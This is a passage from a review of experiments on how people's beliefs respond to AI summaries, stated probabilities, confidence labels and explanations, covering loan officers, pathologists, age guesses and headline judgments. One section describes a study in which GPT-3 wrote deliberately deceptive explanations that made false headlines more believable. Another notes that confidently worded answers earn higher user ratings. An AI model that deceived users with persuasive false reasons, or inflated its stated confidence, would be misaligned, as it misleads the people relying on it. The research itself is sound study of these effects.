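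*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some researched the question with Google and others with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote advice. This comparison is realistic, but the two groups read different things. To remove that difference, the second experiment let 1,979 people type only one query and gave them all the same results whatever they typed, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment used Google for both groups and compared its ordinary results with its AI Overviews.

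Across the experiments, people who learned from a summary spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice, spent less time writing it and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less, and other people were less likely to adopt it. People who learned from a summary still felt their knowledge was shallower when the summary included live web links.

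Some of these measures favour lists for reasons unrelated to how well people understood the material. Twelve websites contain more phrases and odd details than a summary of them, so advice based on them will vary more. Getting the main points of gardening in two minutes may also serve someone well. Participants were paid regardless of how good their advice was, so they had little reason to read further when the summary seemed sufficient.

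Melumad and Yun did not correct what people had learned, so the effect of shallower knowledge on later revision is unknown. Shallower knowledge could make a false answer easier to give up, since people may more readily drop an idea they feel little ownership of. In the firefighter experiments, students who had written out an explanation kept more of their belief after the debriefing. In the small network built from the Quest lawsuit, weakly linked beliefs returned to where they had started once the evidence was gone.

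Shallower knowledge could also make a false answer harder to give up. Readers who compared several sources know of other possible explanations and can turn to one when the first proves wrong, as the warehouse readers did when they learned about the arson. Researchers could test these possibilities by repeating the second experiment with one false claim among the shared facts, retracting it for half of each group, and measuring beliefs on the same day and a month later.

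### What the order of a list does

A ranked list leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, but its order still influences them because they mostly read what is near the top. In 2015, before search engines wrote answers, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in *The search engine manipulation effect*, using five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to learn about election candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but the pages favouring one candidate came first for some participants and last for others. The biased order shifted voting preferences towards the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it.

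The same researchers, with David Lazer and Christo Wilson, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017). Preferences shifted by 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the corresponding earlier experiment. An alert that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%, about a third of its original size. The alerts appeared alongside the results, so they were warnings rather than corrections. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated the shift.

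Tim Draws and colleagues (2021), an independent team, got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics search results that were balanced overall but ranked with more or less bias. The degree of bias made no difference to how much attitudes changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that people had moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. If so, rank matters because it influences what people read, and it has little effect on someone who reads the whole list. That agrees with the rough calculation from the Amazon experiment, where order mattered little once people had read both sources.

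The order of a list also depends on what the reader types. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People's search terms leaned slightly towards what they already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 on six assigned topics and 0.34 when people chose a food or drink themselves. Between 9% and 34% of the terms on the assigned topics favoured one side, for example by mentioning the benefits of caffeine but not its risks. Only 8% of those who chose their own food or drink said they had picked a term to confirm what they thought.

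Leung and Urminsky then assigned the search terms at random, so that prior beliefs could not explain the effect. People who searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" ended up more favourable to nuclear energy than those who searched for "Nuclear energy is bad", by 1.39 standard deviations. Dutch students who searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home 52% of the time, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks. When the researchers gave people identical search results and changed only the term the results supposedly came from, beliefs did not differ, so the search results had caused the gap.

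In another study, participants read ChatGPT's answers to the same one-sided queries. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, yet opposite queries still led to different beliefs, as they had with Google. The gap was 0.50 standard deviations for nuclear energy, much smaller than with Google. It was about the same as with Google for gas prices and larger for crime rates (0.53 against 0.29). The researchers ran the Google and ChatGPT studies separately with different participants, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking lists of sources against AI summaries.

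People who ran a second search of their own ended up at least as close to their original beliefs as people who ran only one. Asking people before the search how the opposite search term might have changed their view, a mild form of the counterexplanation that worked in the firefighter studies, reduced the gap between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale. Asking after people had rated their beliefs was too late to affect those ratings.

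Changing the results worked better. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received a narrow answer, written to be as relevant as possible, and half received a broad one, written to cover several perspectives. Both had the same limit of about 250 words. Beliefs about older people's abilities averaged 3.40 after the narrow answers and 3.98 after the broad ones, and people found the two equally useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky describe this as more belief updating, but it is not necessarily more accurate. The study had no standard for the right belief, and balance can mislead where the evidence mostly favours one side.

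A broad answer might also be easier to correct because it gives the reader alternatives before any retraction, but Leung and Urminsky didn't test retractions.

### Links that nobody checks

The main strength of a list of sources is that readers can check them, and citations are supposed to let readers do the same with a synthesis. Li and Aral tested whether citations raise trust only when that trust is warranted. A representative sample of 4,927 American adults rated the accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness of answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, and some people saw the text presented as an AI answer while others saw the same text presented as traditional search results.

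People trusted the text slightly less when they thought that AI had produced it. Adding references and links raised their trust in the AI answers, even when the links were broken or the references invented, and by just as much. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, but apparently did not check enough to notice which references were false. The effect of references on trust was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, those about inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI.

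The experiment measured trust, but not what people thought about gun control or inflation before and after reading. Higher trust probably means a larger shift in belief, but that is an inference. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the original source seemed credible, so an invented reference might both increase the shift and reduce the share of it that a later correction removes. But a reader who discovers that a reference doesn't exist has an unusually clear reason to discard the answer. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

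Li and Aral also gave some participants a form of answer closer to a probability, in which coloured highlighting showed how confident the AI was in each passage, orange for low confidence and green for high. Highlighting reduced trust and made people less willing to share the answer. The reduction was larger when only the low-confidence passages were coloured than when the high-confidence ones were too, so the green highlighting had some effect.

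The researchers conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green passages, so the experiment can't show the effect of high confidence alone. Participants also gave one trust rating for the whole answer, so the ratings can't distinguish calibrated readers, who would have become more doubtful about only the orange sentences, from readers who came to doubt everything.

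## Probabilities and bare recommendations: loan officers, age guesses and pathologists

Coloured highlighting gives readers only a rough idea of how sure an AI system is. A stated probability is more exact, and a bare recommendation leaves out the uncertainty. Researchers have studied how loan specialists, pathologists and members of the public use these forms of answer. They recorded what people did when they received an answer, but did not then withdraw it.

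### What an ideal reader does with a probability

Suppose 66% of a bank's loan applicants repay on time. A loan specialist reads one application and puts the chance of repayment at 40%. An AI system with calibrated probabilities then puts it at 85%.

The specialist first has to work out how strong the AI's evidence is. The average applicant has odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94, and the AI's 85% is odds of 5.67. The evidence behind the AI's number has therefore multiplied the odds by 5.67 / 1.94 = 2.92, which is its likelihood ratio. If the AI and the specialist rely on separate evidence, the specialist should multiply their own odds by the same amount:

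- specialist's odds = 40 / 60 = 0.67
- combined odds = 0.67 × 2.92 = 1.95, or a probability of 66%

If the AI has already used everything the specialist read, the specialist's 40% is a worse estimate from the same evidence, and the specialist should adopt the AI's 85%. The right belief depends on how much the two sets of evidence overlap, which nobody can tell from the number alone.

Averaging is a poor substitute for this calculation. If the specialist and the AI both arrive at 85% from independent evidence, the average is 85%, but the correct answer is about 94%, because both sets of evidence support the same conclusion.

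Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be hard to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed this in a card game with 703 players. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and said how confident they were. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. For one group, the researchers rigged the sample so that, among piles with the same AI probability, players saw more red cards when the pile contained fewer. Two other groups saw samples that were fair or exaggerated the pile's true colour balance. When players first guessed the less likely colour, those with misleading samples were at least 15 percentage points less likely than the other groups to switch to the more likely one.

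The AI's probabilities were equally well calibrated in all three groups. The groups differed in whether a player's own impression was a good guide to when the AI's number was too high or too low. Recalibrating the AI's probabilities separately for players with different levels of confidence improved their guesses by only about two points. The researchers built the misleading samples on purpose, so the game is evidence that the problem can occur but not of how common it is.

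### Loan specialists and a score cut in two

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) directly compared a probability with something close to a bare recommendation. Coarsening means replacing a detailed signal with a few broad categories, such as reporting only whether a score is above 50. The 149 American participants had worked as loan specialists for 12 years on average. They reviewed real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records showed who had repaid on time. For each application, they estimated the chance of repayment and then approved or denied the loan. They earned 10 cents each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or denied one who hadn't.

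Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application. In another they also saw an AI model's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they learned only whether this estimate was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. The researchers told them the threshold and how accurate the signal was.

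| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and AI score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The yes-or-no signal at 50 beat the full score by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduced the gap to 2.9 points, which was still statistically significant. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the yes-or-no signal. The full score was not reliably better than no AI.

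Specialists did no better with the other two thresholds than with the application alone, so simplicity alone does not make a signal helpful. Because the experiment rewarded right approvals and right denials equally, a specialist should approve whenever repayment is more likely than not. A score of 40 is "above 30", which wrongly suggests approval, and a score of 60 is "below 70", which wrongly suggests denial.

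The AI model had access to everything the specialists saw, so their own impressions added nothing to its score. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI every time would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best signal, the specialists were 8 points worse than the AI alone.

### Why less information can help

The specialists nearly always approved when their stated probability was above 50% and denied when it was below. Their mistakes therefore came from their beliefs, in which they gave their own impression too much weight. A coarse signal can offset this. In an invented example, a specialist might average their own estimate with the AI's and take "above 50" to mean about 80, the typical score in that group.

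| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's own estimate | 30 | 10 |
| AI score | 60 | 95 |
| Average when the specialist sees the score | 45, deny | 52.5, approve |
| Average when the specialist sees "above 50" | 55, approve | 45, deny |
| Best decision | Approve | Approve |

The coarse signal makes a borderline applicant like A look strong enough to overcome the specialist's doubts, but it also makes an excellent applicant like B look weaker. It improves decisions overall if cases like A are more common than cases like B, as they seem to have been in this experiment.

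The signal improves the decision on applicant A but may not make the specialist's belief more accurate. A's true chance of repaying is 60%, but a specialist who takes the signal at face value will think it is about 80%. That error does no harm to someone who only has to approve or deny the loan. Someone who wants to know how likely a claim is, or who may later have to revise the belief, would be better off being told 60%.

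When the specialists could choose, 69 asked for the full score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal and 35 for no AI. Many who set their own threshold chose one above 50, which would probably have helped them less.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found no such advantage for coarse signals. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false with the help of probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were about equally accurate whether they saw the exact probability or only one of three levels, and more accurate either way than without AI. Their accuracy rose more and more steeply as the AI's probability moved from 50% toward 0% or 100%. When accuracy rises this way, merging confident and uncertain predictions into one signal cannot raise average accuracy.

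The main difference from the loan experiment is probably what people knew. The fact-checkers knew things the AI didn't, so they needed to know how sure it was to judge when to overrule it. The loan specialists had no such knowledge, and overruling a good score was always a mistake. The experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, and Agarwal and colleagues expressed all three levels as probabilities, so nobody in that condition saw a bare verdict.

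In both experiments, people gave a confident AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to people's overconfidence in their own judgment rather than to doubts about the AI. They estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work between people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. The fact-checking task would then resemble the loan task, in which people's own judgment added nothing.

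### Over or under 21

A recommendation such as "approve" or "probably true" usually comes without a threshold or an accuracy rate. Kovach and colleagues measured how people's beliefs changed after such recommendations. Their 377 American participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then classed the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for participants' first answers and 66% for their revised ones.

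In about 79% of cases people didn't change their answer at all. When they did, the change depended heavily on what they already believed:

| Belief that the person was over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | From 2.5% to 31.8% |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | Up about 8 points |
| 90% or more | Over 21 | Almost none |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | From 97.6% to 77.6% |

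Kovach and colleagues estimated how confident people must already be before a recommendation that agrees with them stops changing their answers. After a recommendation of "over 21", the average change was indistinguishable from zero among answers that had already put the probability of being over 21 above 0.620. After "under 21", the same was true of answers below 0.310. These figures come from averages across participants, and fewer than half of the participants individually showed a clear threshold.

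The researchers told half of the participants that the AI recognised 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. An "over 21" recommendation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 / 0.30, or about 2.8. If the AI's evidence were independent of the participant's, an ideal reader would raise a belief of 62% to about 82%, 45% to about 69%, and 2.5% to about 7%. Participants barely moved from 62%, moved about 8 points from 45%, and went from 2.5% to 32%.

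The large change after the AI disagreed may have been sensible. Someone who is right only 62% of the time shouldn't be 97.5% sure about a stranger's age, and the disagreement may have made participants realise this. Their failure to change their beliefs when the AI agreed is harder to defend. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy changed their beliefs in much the same way as those who were not.

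One rule that fits these results is that people treat "more likely over 21" as a minimum. If their belief already meets the minimum, they keep it, and otherwise they move part of the way there. When Kovach and colleagues fitted this rule to the data, the minimum came out at 68% and people moved 41% of the distance:

belief after = 0.59 × belief before + 0.41 × 68

For a belief of 2.5%, this gives about 29%, close to the actual 32%. For a belief of 45%, it gives about 54%, and the actual average was about 53%. The fitted minimum differs a little from the 62% above because the researchers estimated it by a different method.

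If people do use such a rule, the same verdict has no measurable effect on readers who already agree and a large effect on those who strongly disagree. Readers who already agreed then have no change in belief to undo when the assistant withdraws its answer, and if they lower their belief anyway, they will end up below where they started.

Kovach and colleagues suggest that a calibrated probability might bring people closer to the ideal reader's calculation, since it indicates how strong the evidence is. They didn't test this, and their reanalysis of another experiment, in which radiologists received an AI's probabilities for X-ray findings, supports it only weakly. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists whose extreme opinions it contradicted shifted the most, and those with middling opinions shifted less. Participants who received bare recommendations responded in much the same way.

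### Pathologists and a number to move towards

When an AI gives a numerical estimate, researchers can measure how far people move towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the staff estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's figure was the estimated share of tumour cells, not a probability, and participants had no measure of how certain the estimate was.

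Participants gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51, but that average covers very different cases. The researchers also calculated how much the AI's estimate and the participant's first estimate each contributed to the final answer, depending on which was closer to the truth.

| | Weight on first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| AI closer to the truth | 0.26 | 0.74 |
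| AI further from the truth | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The pathologists relied much more on the AI when it was better than they were, but they could not entirely ignore it when it was worse.

Both sets of figures probably overstate how well the pathologists told good advice from bad, or how much they followed it. Nobody estimated the images twice without AI. If a pathologist's first estimate was far off, a second one two weeks later would often be closer to the truth, and so to a good AI estimate, even if the pathologist hadn't seen the AI's answer. The 0.51 also comes from a variant of the weight of advice that ignores whether people moved toward the advice or away from it. If someone first estimates 30, sees an AI estimate of 50 and then answers 20, the ordinary measure gives −0.5 because they moved away from the advice, but the variant gives 0.25. Any random difference between a person's two estimates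 therefore counts as following the AI.

The AI reduced the average error from about 14 points to 12. But a genetic test of the tumour needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the decision often depends on which side of that threshold the estimate falls. In 38 of the 560 cases, a participant moved from the right side to the wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 cases, the AI moved a participant from the wrong side to the right one. A ten-second countdown increased the average weight participants gave the AI's estimates from 0.48 to 0.54. It didn't make moves to the wrong side more frequent, but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth.

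### When the stated confidence is wrong

An AI's stated probability is useful only if it roughly matches how often the AI is right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

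| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Miscalibrating the AI's confidence by ten points in either direction reduced people's accuracy by around 5 points, which was more than a third of the benefit of having the AI. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the confidence was about right.

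In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and whether each practice answer was right. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. Ideally, they would have read the overconfident AI's 80% as 70%, but participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence. They followed fewer wrong answers from the overconfident AI but also rejected more right ones, and overall accuracy did not improve.

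Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found larger effects with verbal labels. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own answer. Half of the AI's answers were right. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

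The researchers used these terms in an unusual sense, calling an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated system gives some answers that are miscalibrated in this sense, since three in ten of its 70% claims should turn out false. People gained 20 points when the confidence label happened to match whether the answer was right, and 2 points when it didn't. These gains therefore don't show what a well-calibrated or badly calibrated system would achieve.

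The confidence labels strongly affected whether people adopted the AI's answer. When the AI's answer was correct but labeled low-confidence, participants who had been wrong kept their own answer about six times as often as they switched to the AI's. When it was labeled high-confidence, they switched about twice as often as they kept their own. Participants were also more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI's wrong answer was labeled high-confidence than when it was labeled low-confidence. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of these differences could reflect the puzzles.

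Participants rated high-confidence answers as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was a good guide to accuracy made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judged its assistant by such ratings would have a reason to make it sound more confident than it should.

The way an AI expresses confidence may also change how sure people are of themselves. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study rated their confidence in their estimates at 3.64 on a five-point scale with the AI and 3.30 without it, though they had already seen the images before using the AI. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), several of the researchers behind the city experiment found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether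 decisions were right weakened this effect. Withdrawing one wrong answer would probably do little to reverse it, because the change is in how people judge their own ability, not in whether they believe a particular claim.

Most chatbot answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so readers have to infer confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right. They overestimated less when the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's own confidence.

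### Taking back a number

The coloured-ball experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues showed that even purely numerical evidence can still affect people's beliefs after it is retracted. But a draw is a single piece of evidence with a known strength, whereas a stated probability is someone else's conclusion from evidence the reader can't see. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have withdrawn an AI system's stated probability and measured how much of the change in belief remained.

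If the bank reports that the AI's 85% was for a different applicant, the specialist who went from 40% to 66% should return to 40%. Few people will have worked out the likelihood ratio they would need to undo, so the easiest way to correct the estimate is to remember the original 40%.

In most of these experiments, participants could return to their own estimate because they had to state one before seeing the AI's. Someone who asks an assistant a question usually hasn't made an estimate. When the assistant withdraws its 85%, that person has no earlier number to return to, and the 85 may act as an anchor, as the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel did. Experiments that ask for a first estimate may therefore make retraction look easier than it is in ordinary use.

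A revised probability is harder to adjust to than a withdrawn one. Suppose the bank reports that the AI's score should have been 55% instead of 85%. Since the average applicant repays 66% of the time, a score of 55% is evidence against the applicant, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.63, though it may look like mild support because it is above one half. If the AI's evidence is independent of the specialist's, the specialist should end at about 30%, lower than before they had seen any score. A specialist who drops only from 66% to 50% would seem to have taken the correction seriously but would still be 20 points too high.

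A probability can also be a good estimate when the claim turns out to be false. Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance that chlorine is causing an odd taste in the water, and tests then rule chlorine out. The resident should stop believing chlorine is the cause, but 70% may still have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. If the assistant had instead said "It's the chlorine", its answer would simply have been wrong.

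A small addition to Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment would test this. Their specialists usually stated a probability before and after seeing the AI's signal. The researchers could then tell some of them that the signal had come from another application and ask for the probability again. The answers would show whether specialists find it easier to disregard a score or a yes-or-no signal.

### What developers ask of their models

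In 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asked models to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and made honesty and transparency one of its main values. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

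The experiments give good support to the demand for calibration. In the city experiment, stating too much confidence and stating too little were about equally harmful. OpenAI ranks a hedged correct answer second best, but that holds only if the reader still uses the answer. In the puzzles, people mostly rejected correct answers that carried a low-confidence label, which suggests that the ranking may understate the harm of hedging.

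The evidence doesn't settle whether an honest answer should contain a number. The loan specialists, who knew nothing the AI didn't, made better decisions with a plain yes or no than with the exact score. The number did no harm to the fact-checkers, who had knowledge of their own, and they may need it to decide when to overrule the AI. An assistant rarely knows whether the person asking has such knowledge.

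The signal that worked best for the loan specialists could also conflict with the demand for openness, because a "yes" based on a score of 51 looks the same as one based on a score of 99. Dreyfuss and Hoong explained the threshold to their participants, so the signal misled nobody who understood it. If a chatbot answers "yes, approve the loan" without explaining its threshold, users have to guess how sure it is, and people who have to guess tend to overestimate how often it is right.

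## AI verdicts with and without explanations

An AI system that recommends rejecting a loan can also give reasons, and chatbots usually do so without being asked. Reasons might help people catch mistakes, because a bad argument can reveal a bad answer, but they might also make mistakes more convincing. The firefighter students held on to more of a discredited belief after writing an explanation for it.

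At least six research teams have varied how much support an AI system gives for its answers. None reported measuring people's beliefs after a correction, so their results apply only to how readily people adopt an answer.

An AI's explanation usually gives reasons why the answer is right, and those reasons may have little to do with how the system reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore separates an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches the model's own computation, from its plausibility and usefulness to people. A reader who finds a flaw in an unfaithful explanation hasn't shown that the verdict is wrong, since the system may have reached it some other way.

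### False reasons for false headlines

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared wrong AI verdicts with and without reasons. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines and 28 trivia statements. One false headline claimed that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the deceptive explanation called it true and said he had been honoured for research into HIV.

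The 1,192 American participants each judged 20 statements, either headlines or trivia, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling false statements true or true ones false. Some participants saw only a label, such as "This is true", and others also saw an explanation. Among the 589 people who judged headlines, 289 saw only labels and 300 also saw explanations. The table gives average headline ratings, calculated from the researchers' regression.

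| | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI calls it false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI calls it true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI calls it true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI calls it false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

People believed false headlines 0.71 points more after a deceptive label than after an honest one. With explanations, the gap grew by 0.32 to 1.03. Deceptive labels had the opposite effect on true headlines, lowering belief by 1.01 points relative to honest labels, and by 1.41 with explanations. Danry and colleagues report larger figures for true headlines, −1.72 and −0.72, but those coefficients measure how much the effects on true headlines differ from the effects on false ones.

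After deceptive labels, people still rated true headlines slightly above false ones. After deceptive explanations, they rated the false ones higher.

The 0.71 compares people who received a wrong verdict with people who received a right one, so it does not measure how far people moved from their starting beliefs. Some of the gap arose because honest labels moved people towards the truth. For the same reason, a deceptive explanation added only about 0.25 points to the effect of a deceptive label alone.

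A deceptive AI verdict raised belief in false trivia statements by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation raised it by only another 0.01. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so accept a verdict on it without an explanation. If so, explanations matter most when people already resist the claim.

Some explanations wouldn't have supported the verdict even if they had been true, such as one that treated an honour for HIV research as proof of a Nobel Prize. These raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than logically valid explanations did. The researchers take this as an argument for teaching logic. But many of the valid explanations asserted an invented fact, for example that Joe Biden had never visited US troops in Poland, and logic doesn't help readers detect those. Most of the explanations were a sentence or two long and didn't link causes to effects,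 so the experiment compares giving reasons with giving none and doesn't test causal narratives.

People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deception. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more after seeing deceptive labels, but trust didn't reliably increase the added effect of explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more susceptible to a deceptive explanation of it.

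At the end, the researchers told participants that some of the feedback had been deceptive, but didn't ask for the ratings again. Repeating the ratings would have shown whether a false explanation still affects people more than a false label does after they learn of the deception.

### Honest mistakes

Danry and colleagues chose explanations that would mislead, whereas Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied an AI that made ordinary mistakes. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income, using a short table of facts about the person. OpenAI's GPT-4o also predicted each case and was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive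 or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. They raised reliance, meaning how often people's answers matched the AI's, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. It fell just short of significance for the persuasive style. Extreme persuasion seems to have put some people off, and it also slowed them down.

Explanations led people to follow a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate, and an exploratory analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so the extra mistakes offset the extra successes.

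Participants learned after every case whether their own answer was right, so anyone who had followed a wrong prediction was corrected within seconds, but the researchers never asked about the same case again. The feedback could still have made people warier of the AI in general. It didn't cancel the effect of the neutral explanations over 20 cases, though an average over all the cases can't show whether the effect was fading by the end.

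Marusich and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction before they had formed a view, so the study measured whether people agreed with the AI, not whether it changed their minds. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked for people's own answers first. They also came unusually close to varying only the form of an explanation and not its content. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Three groups also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text. A fourth group got no explanation.

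When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a chart. Highlighting had no reliable effect. The estimate for text is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22, but even a doubling of the odds is a large effect when every form gave the same information.

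People switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. For participants with no experience of AI who read the text, the figures were 77% and 73%, so the text persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced participants told the cases apart better, switching in 51% and 37% of them. These subgroup figures are descriptive, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance.

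Few participants seem to have read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it. In that case the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, which probably gave them little reason to keep reading. Across the study, participants spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. In 45% of cases they spent under five seconds.

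### Screening proposals for a competition

A field experiment tested this comparison in a real screening job. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, needed to screen 48 entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers did the screening, and GPT-4 recommended whether each entry should pass or fail. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

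In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it favoured rejection. AI recommendations led to better decisions than no AI, whether or not they came with rationales. Adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the recommendations but did not further improve their decisions.

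Screeners were more likely to follow the AI's verdict when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. The researchers infer that people use coherence as a shortcut for judging correctness. Similarly, in Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors are more confident in a verdict when the story supporting it is complete and consistent.

The paper's claims seem to have changed over time. An earlier version had the more hopeful title *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025). *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade-press report, describes results less favourable to rationales than the 2025 paper's. In this account, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales overruled the AI less often when it was wrong, so they rejected more entries that an independent expert panel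 would have let through. In both accounts, rationales increased compliance without improving on a bare recommendation. The accounts differ on whether an AI with rationales was still better than none.

Quality was measured by agreement with experts, since nobody knows yet which projects would have succeeded. Screeners are also least likely to hear about their wrong rejections, because entries that pass go on to further judges and rejected ones usually get no further review.

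*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and members of the public, in which AI explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

### Detail, tone and changing sides

Wu and colleagues, who found that more detailed answers changed beliefs more, also varied how confident the answers sounded in the same experiment. Hedged answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure", assertive ones used words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence answers, the language model's default, used neither. Participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be set to 50, so everyone had to take a side.

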